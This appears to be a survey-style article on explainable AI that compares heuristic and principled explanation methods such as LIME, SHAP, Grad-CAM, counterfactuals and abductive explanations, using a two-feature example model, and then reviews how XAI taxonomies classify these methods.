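# Heuristic and Principled Methods in Explainable AI

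## Models, predictions and the methods that explain them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research into methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems. These systems have usually learned their behavior from data, so there is no written rule to look up when a bank's software turns down a loan application or a hospital's software rates a patient as high-risk. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) describe an explanation of such a system as an account of how or why a given input led to a given output. Researchers often divide XAI methods into heuristic methods, which don't guarantee that what they report about the system is correct, and principled methods, which follow from axioms, logic or a precise definition.

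In this field, a *model* is a function that takes an input and returns an output. The input consists of *features*, such as an applicant's income or a patient's age, and each feature has its own range of possible values. The model is a classifier if its output is a category, such as "grant" or "refuse", and a regression model if its output is a number. An *instance* is a particular input, with a value for every feature, whose output somebody wants explained. The *input space* is the set of all combinations of feature values that the model could receive, including those that never appear in the data.

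*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Each record has 46 features, including age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest x-ray findings, and the model outputs the patient's probability of dying. One patient's 46 values make an instance. The input space is far larger than the set of patients. Eighteen of the features are continuous, and even if each of the other 28 takes only two values, those 28 alone can combine in 2²⁸ ways, about 268 million. The model returns a probability even for combinations that describe nobody, such as a patient with diabetes and cancer whose count of other diseases is zero.

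People call a model a *black box* when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons for this. The function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as with deep neural networks, where a single prediction can take millions of multiplications. Or it may be proprietary, as with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, and the company behind it does not publish the formula.

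### Why accuracy is not enough

A mid-1990s project on the pneumonia data shows what can go wrong. Neural networks predicted deaths better than any other method. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor; guessing gives 0.5.) The project also tried a system that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying.

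Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, and one that sent asthmatics home because of this pattern could have killed them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix this fault, such as dropping the asthma feature, but they could not know which other patterns of the same kind the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead.

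Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. In the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar (2025) lists similar cases in which flaws did not lower the measured performance, including a model meant to detect whales in sound recordings that relied on artifacts of the audio files.

The asthma rule also shows that "explanation" can mean two different things. The rule described exactly how the rule-based model arrived at its predictions, but it was wrong as medicine. Martens and colleagues make the same distinction with a loan, where "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". XAI methods address the first question. A method can answer it perfectly even when the relationship the model learned is the reverse of the real one, and the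 answer is often most useful in such cases.

### Readable models and post hoc explanations

There are two ways to get an explanation from machine learning. One is to train only models that people can read. Linear regression and short decision trees are the standard examples. Caruana and colleagues proposed a richer model, whose output is the sum of one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor can look at each curve separately. On the pneumonia data this model scored an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, which combine too many trees for anyone to follow. This model too had learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the mistake was confined to its own graph, which an expert could delete or redraw.

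The other way is to leave the model as it is and apply a separate procedure after training, which produces a *post hoc explanation*. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of methods for the computer analysis of tissue samples, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two approaches by whether the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A post hoc explanation is not part of it, and they caution against assuming that such an explanation reveals the model's true internal reasoning.

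Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rudin wants readable models for all high-stakes decisions and thinks the supposed loss of accuracy is mostly a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. Others doubt that users need an explanation if the tool works. Innani and colleagues report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered performance and generalizability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only recommended.

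The boundary is also less clear than the two terms suggest. Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber (2025), in *Approaching Principles of XAI*, point out that people cannot follow even a transparent model if it is too large or if its features mean nothing to them. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, notes that users of logistic regression, a standard example of a readable model, normally have to process its coefficients further before they can interpret them. Still, the dispute over heuristic and principled methods is mainly about post hoc explanation, because only there is the explanation separate from the model, so the two may not match.

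### The forms an explanation can take

Suppose that a bank's model has refused someone a loan. A post hoc method might return any of several kinds of object.

An explanation method might use *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the model's output. For example, it might attribute part of the output to an applicant's income, part to job tenure, and perhaps a small amount in the applicant's favor to age. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines feature attribution as the narrow problem of splitting a single prediction into contributions from the features, and treats "explanation" as the broader category.

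An explanation method might instead return a set of decisive features without scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls this explanation by feature selection. For example, if the set contains income and existing debt, the model refuses the loan whenever those two features have the applicant's values.

A *surrogate model* is a simpler model fitted to imitate the original, either over the whole input space or only near one instance. The applicant, or more likely the bank's analyst, reads the surrogate instead of the original. The weights in a linear surrogate can also serve as feature scores, so the two forms of explanation overlap.

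A *counterfactual explanation* names a small change to the input that would have changed the output, for example that the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant's income been above $3,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions and turned the search for one into a minimization problem. Write x for the actual input, x′ for an altered one and y′ for the output the applicant wants. The method looks for the x′ that minimizes

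λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large when the altered input does not produce the wanted output, the second measures how much the input changed, and the weight λ balances the two.

Explanations for images usually take the form of a *heat map*. The method computes gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colors the image accordingly. In pathology, such maps mark the regions of a tissue slide that most influence a diagnosis, but they don't show what the model does with those regions. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

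Finally, a method can explain a prediction by finding the training examples that most influenced it, a type of explanation listed in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). For the loan, these might be a handful of earlier borrowers who defaulted.

People use these objects to answer different questions, so two of them can differ without contradicting each other. Martens and colleagues imagine a rejected applicant who receives a ranking of the top 100 features, when a counterfactual would have shown that another $200 of income was enough for approval. The ranking may be accurate, but it is a poor answer to what this applicant probably wanted to know.

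### From expert systems to learned models

Explaining AI once largely meant translating a program's rules into plain language. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on treating infections, used hand-written rules and could answer questions about its advice by putting the rules it had used into English. Ronge and colleagues recount that critics objected that reciting a rule does not justify it, and developers of the next generation of these *expert systems* tried to do better. GUIDON (1982), which used MYCIN's knowledge to teach medical students, added 200 tutoring rules and kept track of what each student already knew. BLAH (1980) already used counterfactuals. Then the market for expert systems collapsed. Some researchers had begun to study how to explain neural networks in the 1990s, but little new work on explanation appeared from the end of that decade until the early 2010s. When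 neural networks returned, researchers had no written rules to translate, and first had to find whatever took their place in a trained network. The name XAI is generally traced to a project of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Molnar dates the field's explosive growth to around 2015 and notes that methods applicable to any model attracted particular attention.

### A model with two features

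Real models are too large for anyone to check an explanation against everything they do. A very small one avoids this difficulty. Létoffé and colleagues use a regression tree with two features, each of which is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). The same three researchers had introduced it in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), a paper on a method of scoring features, where they adapted it from a statistics textbook and changed the outputs. Writing f(1,0) for the output when feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0, the whole model is this:

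| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The instance is (1,1), and the output to explain is f(1,1) = 1.

No explanation method is needed to see that the model outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, regardless of feature 2. Changing feature 1 to 0 raises the output to 1.5 if feature 2 stays at 1, and lowers it to −0.5 if feature 2 is also changed to 0.

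Feature 2 affects this model's output only when feature 1 is 0, which is not the case for this instance. The output is then either −0.5 or 1.5, depending on feature 2, and this difference is larger than any that feature 1 produces. Someone who wants to explain this instance alone can ignore feature 2 and answer that the output was 1 because feature 1 was 1, but someone who sees the output as the result of the whole function, and asks what each feature contributes to it, may want to take feature 2 into account.

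Established methods disagree about these four rows, and the problem also occurs beyond toy models. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* cites findings that post hoc methods systematically disagree on the same instances of the same black boxes. The table fully specifies what the small model does, so the disagreement there must come from differences in what each method counts as a reason. What, then, justifies a user of such a method in concluding that the output was 1 *because of this*?

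## What "heuristic" and "principled" mean when said of an explanation method

Someone who concludes that a model's output was 1 because feature 1 was 1 might support this with a proof, the axioms behind the explanation method, a precise statement of what the method looks for, or the accuracy of its calculation. Researchers call a method "heuristic" when it lacks any one of these four kinds of support, and "principled", "rigorous" or "formal" when it has that kind, often without specifying which one they mean. This causes confusion about even the best-known methods. LIME fits a simple surrogate model near the instance, and SHAP scores the features with a formula from game theory. Some papers present SHAP as the principled alternative to LIME, while others list both as heuristics.

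### Proof over the whole input space

The strictest usage comes from researchers who apply automated reasoning, which mechanizes logical proof, to machine learning. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) calls an approach heuristic if it examines only inputs close to the instance being explained, and rigorous if its explanations hold over the entire input space. Its examples of heuristic approaches are LIME and Anchors (which returns a short if-then rule).

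Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. But a toad in the same dataset has all four, and the model classifies it as an amphibian. The explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues computed instead has six features: no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail. The model classifies any animal with these six features as a reptile, whatever its other features are.

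To test explanations in bulk, they translated models made of many small decision trees into logical formulas. A solver, a program that decides whether a formula can be true, then either found a counterexample (an input that matched the explanation but received a different output) or proved that none existed. On four of the five datasets, between 80.5% and 99.7% of Anchors explanations and between 61.3% and 94.1% of LIME explanations had a counterexample. On the fifth, a dataset of online loans, the figures were 3.0% for Anchors and 24.0% for LIME. An explanation counts as a failure if it has even one counterexample anywhere in the input space, including one that describes an applicant who could not exist. The percentages therefore don't show how often the explanations go wrong on inputs that a bank or a court would meet.

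In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) used this contrast to divide the whole field into *formal* and *non-formal* explanations. In their motivating story, a bank's AI refuses Clive's application and approves his friend Bessie's, but explains both decisions by an age between 30 and 45 and an income between 50,000 and 70,000. The definition of a formal explanation rules this out. The main type, the *abductive explanation*, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output and from which no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Two applicants who share those values therefore can't receive different decisions. For the instance (1,1) of the two-feature model, the set contains only feature 1.

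Other researchers have adopted this usage. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) describes LIME, SHAP and Anchors as often relying on heuristic techniques, and logic-based explanations as provably correct. *Towards Explainable Meta-Learning for DDoS Detection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022) sorts all XAI methods into "heuristic" and "rigorous". It puts SHAP under "heuristic" and lists only two entries under "rigorous", both based on logic.

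### Why readable models count as non-formal

Marques-Silva and his collaborators class decision trees as non-formal explanations, even though a decision tree is its own exact description. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) discusses readable models under the heading "Non-Formal Explanations", together with model-agnostic methods and heat maps for neural networks. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) also lists "intrinsic interpretability" as a kind of non-formal XAI. Zhou and colleagues likewise classify decision trees and linear regression as heuristic methods.

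The objection to trees is that their explanations contain superfluous parts. People usually explain a tree's output by listing the tests on the instance's path. Suppose a tree for the two-feature model tests feature 2 first and feature 1 second. The path for (1,1) is then "feature 2 is 1 and feature 1 is 1", although feature 2 makes no difference once feature 1 is 1. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which learned trees often had this fault in more than 80% of their paths. Marques-Silva concludes that decision trees can hardly be called interpretable, at least if interpretability goes with short explanations.

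But this fault is much milder than the one in the pit viper example. Every input that matches the path does get the output 1, and the explanation is just longer than necessary. "Non-formal" thus covers both explanations that may be false of the model and true ones that include unnecessary conditions. Rudin argues for readable models because their explanations match what the model computes, and the redundancy of tree paths doesn't refute that.

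### Derivation from axioms

Lundberg and Lee (2017) use "heuristic" in a different sense in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Running LIME requires choosing how to weight the inputs near the instance, how to measure the surrogate's error, and how heavily to penalize a complicated surrogate. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's developers made these choices heuristically, and start instead from three properties that feature scores should have, including that the scores and a baseline value add up to the output. They prove that only one set of scores has all three, and work out which weights make a LIME-style surrogate produce those scores. A forerunner of the paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), describes the benefit as "axiom-based justifications for otherwise arbitrary parameter choices".

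By this standard SHAP is principled, but it still fails the test of proof over the whole input space. The two-feature model shows that even exact scores fail, so the cause is not just that SHAP software usually only estimates them, a fact Marques-Silva stresses in his criticism of SHAP. If all four inputs are equally likely, the exact SHAP scores for (1,1) are 0 for feature 1 and 0.25 for feature 2. Yet fixing feature 1 at 1 guarantees the output, while fixing feature 2 at 1 allows an output of either 1 or 1.5. The axioms permit these scores because they don't require a feature that guarantees the output to receive a positive score.

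Some methods are used for years before anyone derives them from a theory. Grad-CAM is a popular way to produce heat maps for image classifiers. A layer of the network turns the image into many *activation maps*, small grids that each record where the layer responded to some pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values, then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, criticizes methods of this family for relying on heuristics and lacking a solid theory, and then tries to supply one.

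Cai treats the positions in the grid as players in a game and asks for each position's *Shapley value*, the game-theoretic share of a joint payoff on which SHAP is also based. The proof replaces the network with a linear approximation, as if the class score changed at a constant rate when positions are removed. Write A for the activation of map i at position j and W for the gradient there. The Shapley value of position j is then

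φ(j) = Σᵢ W(i,j) · A(i,j).

Grad-CAM uses each map's average gradient in place of W(i,j). Apart from its removal of negative values, it therefore gives the Shapley values if the gradient is the same at every position in a map, as it is when the next layer of the network only averages each map. Grad-CAM now has a derivation, but it is exact only for certain layers and only for a linearized version of the network. Other researchers used the same kind of theory to change the method. According to the review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), the developers of LIFT-CAM questioned the use of a heuristic to set the weights and used estimates of SHAP-like scores instead.

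Researchers can also come to understand a heuristic method better without giving it axioms. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) gave the first theoretical analysis of LIME in *Explaining the Explainer*. They proved that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME finds features that matter. They also showed that LIME can miss important features when its parameters are badly chosen.

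### A precise objective

Besides requiring an explanation to satisfy axioms, a researcher can ask what question the method is supposed to answer. In *Position*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling on objectives and ways to evaluate them. They call such methods ad hoc and cite LIME as an example, because its users must choose a neighborhood around the instance and nobody has specified what aspect of the explanation this choice should control. They make a similar complaint about methods that extract "concepts" from neural networks without defining what a concept is.

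Moshkovitz and colleagues' positive example is the counterfactual explanation, which has the explicit goal of finding a minimal change to the input that changes the model's output. Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the altered input through the model. In their view, a method's objective has to specify what the method explains and to whom, but it need not be mathematical, since human judgment may be part of it. SHAP is harder to classify. Its score has an exact definition, but as they point out, feature-based explanations in general have no agreed definition, and a user who receives a score of 0.25 may not know which question it answers.

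A precise objective doesn't ensure that the recipient learns much. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a person who knows a model's output for one instance and receives an explanation of it. The paper calls the explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways in which the models compatible with that output could classify a random sample of other inputs. Counterfactual explanations and gradients are uninformative if the person knows only that the model is a differentiable function, though counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how fast the model's output can change. SHAP scores and Anchors-style rules are uninformative if the person knows only that the model is a decision tree, but become informative once the person can assume that the tree is shallow. So even when a method meets its own definition exactly, what a user may conclude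 about other inputs depends on what they already know about the model.

### Exact and approximate calculation

Finally, "heuristic" can describe how a program computes a quantity that is already clearly defined. In general, exact SHAP scores require evaluating every subset of the features. For the 46 features in the pneumonia data, that is 2⁴⁶ subsets, or about 70 trillion. Some models allow shortcuts, and Marques-Silva mentions binary decision trees as one case where exact calculation is feasible. For most others, programs estimate the scores from a sample of the subsets. The word has a similar meaning in "heuristic estimators", which are procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity without proving the answer.

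This kind of heuristic does no harm if the error is known to be small enough. Suppose one feature has an estimated score of 0.30, another has 0.10, and neither estimate can be off by more than 0.01. Anyone who wants to know which feature scored higher can treat the estimates as exact. If the estimates were 0.105 and 0.100, an error of that size could reverse the order.

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, lacked such a bound for years. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) reports that, when it was first submitted, nobody had proved how accurate the estimator is for a given number of samples, unless it evaluates nearly all subsets. The paper introduces a slightly modified version, Leverage SHAP, which has such a guarantee and halved the error on average in experiments. The guarantee bounds the distance between the estimate and the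 exact SHAP score, so it does not help with the two-feature model, where the exact scores are themselves the problem.

### Seven methods compared

The table applies the four standards to methods that people often call heuristic or principled without qualification.

| Method | Proof over the whole input space | Derivation from axioms | Precise objective | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | No | No | In part: it minimizes a stated error, but over a neighborhood with no fixed meaning | No, it samples inputs |
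| Anchors | No | No | Yes: a rule that seldom fails on altered copies of the instance | No, it samples inputs |
| Exact SHAP scores | No | Yes | Yes for the score, unclear for its use | Yes |
| Sampled SHAP scores | No | Yes, for the scores they estimate | As for exact scores | No, but some versions bound the error |
| Grad-CAM | No | Only afterwards, and under an approximation | No | Yes, though only of its own formula |
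| Counterfactuals | Only that the altered input changes the output | No | Yes | Often not: the search can miss the smallest change |
| Abductive explanations | Yes | No, they follow from a logical definition | Yes | Yes |

Counterfactual explanations are hard to classify as formal or non-formal. Running the model once on the altered input proves that the output changes, as conclusively as a logical solver could. But proving that no smaller change would also have worked requires ruling out every smaller change, which an ordinary numerical search doesn't do.

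The method with the most favorable row is also not always the one to use. Finding an abductive explanation requires a logical representation of the model, so someone who can only submit inputs and look at outputs can't find one. Izza and colleagues, who work on formal explanations, acknowledge that the approach doesn't scale to some kinds of model and that people may find the results hard to relate to.

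### What researchers build and practitioners choose

Moshkovitz and colleagues support their complaint about missing objectives with two surveys. In the first, a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023–2024. By Gemini's count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability, although about 20% were mainly theoretical. About 56% reported experiments on whether explanations are faithful to the model being explained, and 11% reported a study with human users.

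The researchers checked the language model's work by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of one in eight would hardly change the finding that most papers propose new methods, but a figure as low as 11% could consist largely of mistakes. The survey also recorded only what papers claim, without judging whether the claims are right. Half of the papers were mainly about models that are interpretable by construction and a quarter were about post hoc explanation of black boxes, so the results describe a broader field than the one in which LIME and SHAP compete. The dates are also slightly inconsistent, because the detailed results include ICLR 2025. A further check of papers from two 2025 conferences found even fewer formal definitions, with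 none at the computer vision conference and 3.6% at the language processing conference.

The second survey asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post hoc explanations. Respondents could select several reasons for choosing their method; 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited its popularity, and 29.4% said it was "backed by rigorous research and testing". Nearly a quarter had not evaluated whether the explanations were correct, and some of them assumed so because the explanations matched expectations. Still, 76.5% said the method had helped them moderately or significantly.

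This group is so small that each person accounts for almost three percentage points, and 70.6% of its members worked in academia, so it can't represent industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Of their 43 respondents, they left out the nine who used only readable models, six of whom cited rigorous backing. That answer is also worded too broadly to show a preference for principled methods in any of the four senses, because a method with no axioms or proofs could have "rigorous testing" behind it.

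Moshkovitz and colleagues also respond to three arguments for continuing to develop ad hoc methods first. One is that many existing methods are so flawed that building theory on them would be a waste, and researchers should try others instead. They reply that by foundations they mean clear goals and evaluations for future methods, and that theorems about current ones are only a small part of this. Another argument is that quick, unrigorous methods help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years. They reply that neglecting the long term is shortsighted because a good framework keeps researchers from wasting effort on dead ends. This is more of a prediction than a rebuttal, and their own respondents mostly reported that the methods had helped. They ask researchers to change their priorities, not to stop developing new methods.

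The last argument is that theory tends to follow practice in machine learning. Deep learning worked long before anyone could explain why, and its theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could tell they were making progress because predictions became measurably more accurate, and that XAI has no comparable measure. This seems to be their best reply. Theory has followed practice for LIME and Grad-CAM, but it has mostly clarified what these methods compute. A proof that LIME recovers the gradient of a linear model doesn't establish that the gradient is what a loan officer needs to know.

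## How taxonomies sort explanation methods

Most surveys of XAI classify methods by criteria other than whether they are heuristic or principled. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that classify XAI methods and found only three distinctions they broadly shared.

### Stage, scope and applicability

*Stage* separates explanations built into a model from post hoc explanations. *Scope* separates explanations of one output (*local*) from explanations of the whole model (*global*). *Applicability* depends on what the method needs from the model. A *model-agnostic* method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model. A *model-specific* method uses something inside the model, such as its gradients, and works only on models that have it.

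Speith applies the third distinction only to post hoc methods. In *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) count every built-in explanation as model-specific, because it requires a particular kind of model. Either way, there are six combinations instead of eight, and all six contain methods.

| | One output (local) | Whole model (global) |
|---|---|---|
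| Built in | The path of one instance through a readable decision tree | The complete tree |
| Post hoc, model-agnostic | LIME | TREPAN |
| Post hoc, model-specific | Grad-CAM | Network Dissection |

TREPAN, from 1995, queries a model and grows a decision tree that imitates it. Network Dissection assigns concepts to the filters of an image network, which are units that each respond to some visual pattern. It compares where a filter responds with where people have labeled a color, texture or object, and chooses the concept with the greatest overlap.

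Two closely related methods show how much scope matters. A *partial dependence plot* gives the model's average output over a dataset for each value of one feature. An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve gives the output for one instance as that feature changes and the instance's other features stay fixed. In the two-feature model, with its four possible inputs as the dataset, changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 raises the average output from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the output for the instance (1,1) from 1.5 to 1. Changing feature 2 from 0 to 1 raises the average from 0.25 to 1.25, while the instance's output stays at 1. Both methods are post hoc and model-agnostic, and both sets of numbers are correct, but someone who used the average to explain this instance would get the direction of feature 1's effect wrong.

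Researchers still use the scheme. Innani and colleagues place explanation methods for pathology on the same three axes and add a level between local and global, for a region of tissue or a whole slide. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which checks explanations of image models against human gaze, sorts methods by when they are applied, their scope and the model access they need. It then sorts them by what they return and how they compute it. According to *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a framework for unifying XAI methods, the three distinctions remain the common way to organize the field, although several labels can be valid for a hybrid method.

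A method's label often depends on how the method is used. A decision tree is a built-in explanation if it makes the predictions, and a post hoc one if it is a surrogate, trained to imitate another model. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) applies this distinction by excluding trees that serve as predictors and keeping those that serve as surrogates. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool for reasoning about decision trees, so the tool is model-specific. But if the tree is a surrogate that imitates a black box well enough, the tool is "conditionally" model-agnostic.

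Scope can shift in the same way. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that a feature attribution method can give local or global insight depending on how one aggregates its results. SpRAy, for example, groups the heat maps of many individual images to find patterns in the model's overall behavior.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Beyond the three shared distinctions, the papers that Speith reviewed diverge. Speith divides them into four groups.

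Some taxonomies classify methods by *functioning*, meaning how they get information out of the model. One class of methods perturbs the input slightly and observes the output, another uses the model's structure, and a third combines explanations from other methods. Other taxonomies classify by *result*, such as feature importance, a surrogate model or a set of examples. Speith expects taxonomies based on functioning to suit people who develop methods, and those based on result to suit people choosing a method for an application, who usually know what sort of explanation their users need.

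*Conceptual* taxonomies describe each method along several separate dimensions, beginning with stage, scope and applicability. Researchers can keep adding dimensions, and one of the reviewed papers has more than 30, which is too many to give an overview. *Mixed* taxonomies first divide methods by stage and applicability, then list four classes side by side at the lowest level: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

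Speith looked up seven popular methods in these taxonomies and found that they often classified the same method differently. LIME is a "surrogate model" in one taxonomy, an "explanation by simplification" in another and a "feature importance" method in a third. These labels are mostly compatible, because the first two name the same class and the third describes how LIME uses its surrogate, reading each feature's importance from the surrogate's weights.

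Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, two feature attribution methods for neural networks, are harder to classify. Both compare the instance with a reference input, such as a black image. Integrated gradients averages the network's gradient along a path from the reference to the instance. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs for the two inputs and passes it back through the network layer by layer. A 2019 taxonomy by Samek and Müller puts integrated gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under use of the model's structure. A 2021 taxonomy by McDermid and colleagues classifies DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and integrated gradients as gradient-based.

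Both classifications are defensible because each method runs the network on at least one input other than the instance, which resembles perturbation, and also uses the network's internals. The classifications contradict each other because the taxonomies allow only one of the two labels, even though both apply.

Speith finds that diagrams throughout the field show overlapping categories as mutually exclusive. The problem is worst in mixed taxonomies. LIME plausibly belongs in all four of their lowest classes, since it simplifies the model, scores features, can display the scores as a heat map and explains one output. "Local" is a value of scope, "visual" describes how an explanation looks and "simplification" describes how a method works, so a taxonomy should not force a choice among them. Two of the mixed taxonomies also exclude visual and local explanations from the model-specific methods,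 although gradient heat maps are visual, local and model-specific.

Speith did not select the eleven papers systematically, and most of the seven methods appear in only some of the taxonomies, so the review can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are. But the reversal of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT shows that a reader can't safely assume a method's label in one taxonomy applies in another.

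Speith proposes three remedies. The first is a combined taxonomy that starts from stage, scope and applicability, adds functioning, result and output format as dimensions, and lets a method have several values on the same dimension. The second is a searchable database of classified methods, and the third is a decision tree whose questions lead people to a suitable method.

Allowing several labels removes the false choices, but researchers still have to agree on what each label covers. Speith's combined taxonomy puts counterfactual explanations under feature relevance, along with TCAV, which measures how much a user-chosen concept matters to an image class. Speith concedes that the two methods give people quite different information, and suggests subclasses. Schwalbe and Finzel instead put counterfactuals in a separate class with other contrastive explanations.

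### A synthesis of more than 70 surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy is conceptual in Speith's sense, but far larger. They reviewed over 70 surveys published up to early 2021, merged synonymous terms, and arranged the results in the order in which someone would build an explanation system. The builder first defines the problem, which includes the task and how readable the model already is. The builder then chooses an *explanator*, the component that produces the explanations. This part of the taxonomy covers applicability (which Schwalbe and Finzel call *portability*), locality, the type of output, its presentation, and whether users can interact with it. The last part covers metrics, which they divide into those that require no people, those that require people's judgments on a simplified task, and those that require a trial in the real application.

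They then describe more than 50 methods in these terms. Every method gets an entry in each column, so a researcher doesn't have to choose between classifying LIME as local and classifying it as a surrogate. The scheme doesn't prevent inconsistencies, though. The text presents the partial dependence plot as global and ICE as its local equivalent, whereas the summary table marks ICE as global and leaves the partial dependence plot unmarked.

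Schwalbe and Finzel call the taxonomy complete, meaning that it includes the relevant aspects they found in the literature. It is therefore likely to miss whatever the earlier surveys overlooked. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, object that nearly all such surveys concentrate on the model's predictions. They classify explanations by six parts of a data analysis project: the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the way results reach the user. Most existing XAI methods fall under the model's output. Classifying LIME and SHAP more finely does little to help a user who wants to know whether the training data were good.

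### Two meanings of "local"

In the two-feature model, feature 1 alone guarantees the output for the instance (1,1), so it is the abductive explanation for that output. The explanation is local under most taxonomies because it concerns a single output. However, Ignatiev and colleagues call such explanations "global" and reserve "local" for LIME and Anchors.

They are using the word for how much of the input space a method takes into account, not for scope. Writing v for the instance, X for the chosen set of features and f for the model, the guarantee of an abductive explanation is:

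for every input x: if x has the same values as v on the features in X, then f(x) = f(v).

This explanation's scope is one output, f(v), but its *range of validity*, the set of inputs for which its claim should hold, is the whole input space. The two properties vary separately.

| What the method explains | Claim limited to some inputs | Claim about all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One output | LIME: inputs near the instance | Abductive explanation |
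| Whole model | Partial dependence plot: inputs built from a dataset | A readable decision tree |

Schwalbe and Finzel's definition combines two properties: where an explanation is valid and what it explains. They call an explanation local if it is valid in a neighborhood of one or more given inputs and explains why the model made a given decision. A global explanation is valid in the complete input space and explains how the model decides. An abductive explanation is valid in the complete input space but explains why the model made a given decision, so it meets half of each definition. For most of the methods they discuss, the two properties agree, which is probably why the definition causes them no problems.

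The word "global" can also make an abductive explanation sound more comprehensive than it is. The rule "if feature 1 is 1, the output is 1" is true for all four inputs of the small model, but for the two inputs where feature 1 is 0, it is true only because its condition isn't met. It doesn't show that the output for those inputs is 1.5 or −0.5. The more features an explanation fixes, the fewer inputs it describes. If it fixes six yes-or-no features, only one input in 64 meets the condition. A global explanation in the usual sense, such as the complete four-row table, describes the model's behavior for every input.

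A reader who knows only the usual sense of "local" could take it to mean that an explanation is approximate or unreliable beyond the instance. This applies to LIME but not to abductive explanations. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of formal methods, calls abductive explanations "model-precise", which avoids the ambiguity.

The meaning of "scope" also varies between taxonomies. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) divide scope into "justification", for explanations that focus on a specific decision or group of decisions, and "teaching", for everything else. One of their examples of teaching is asking how much a feature would have to change to alter the decision. Under most taxonomies, the answer would be a local, counterfactual explanation.

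### Model access and guarantees

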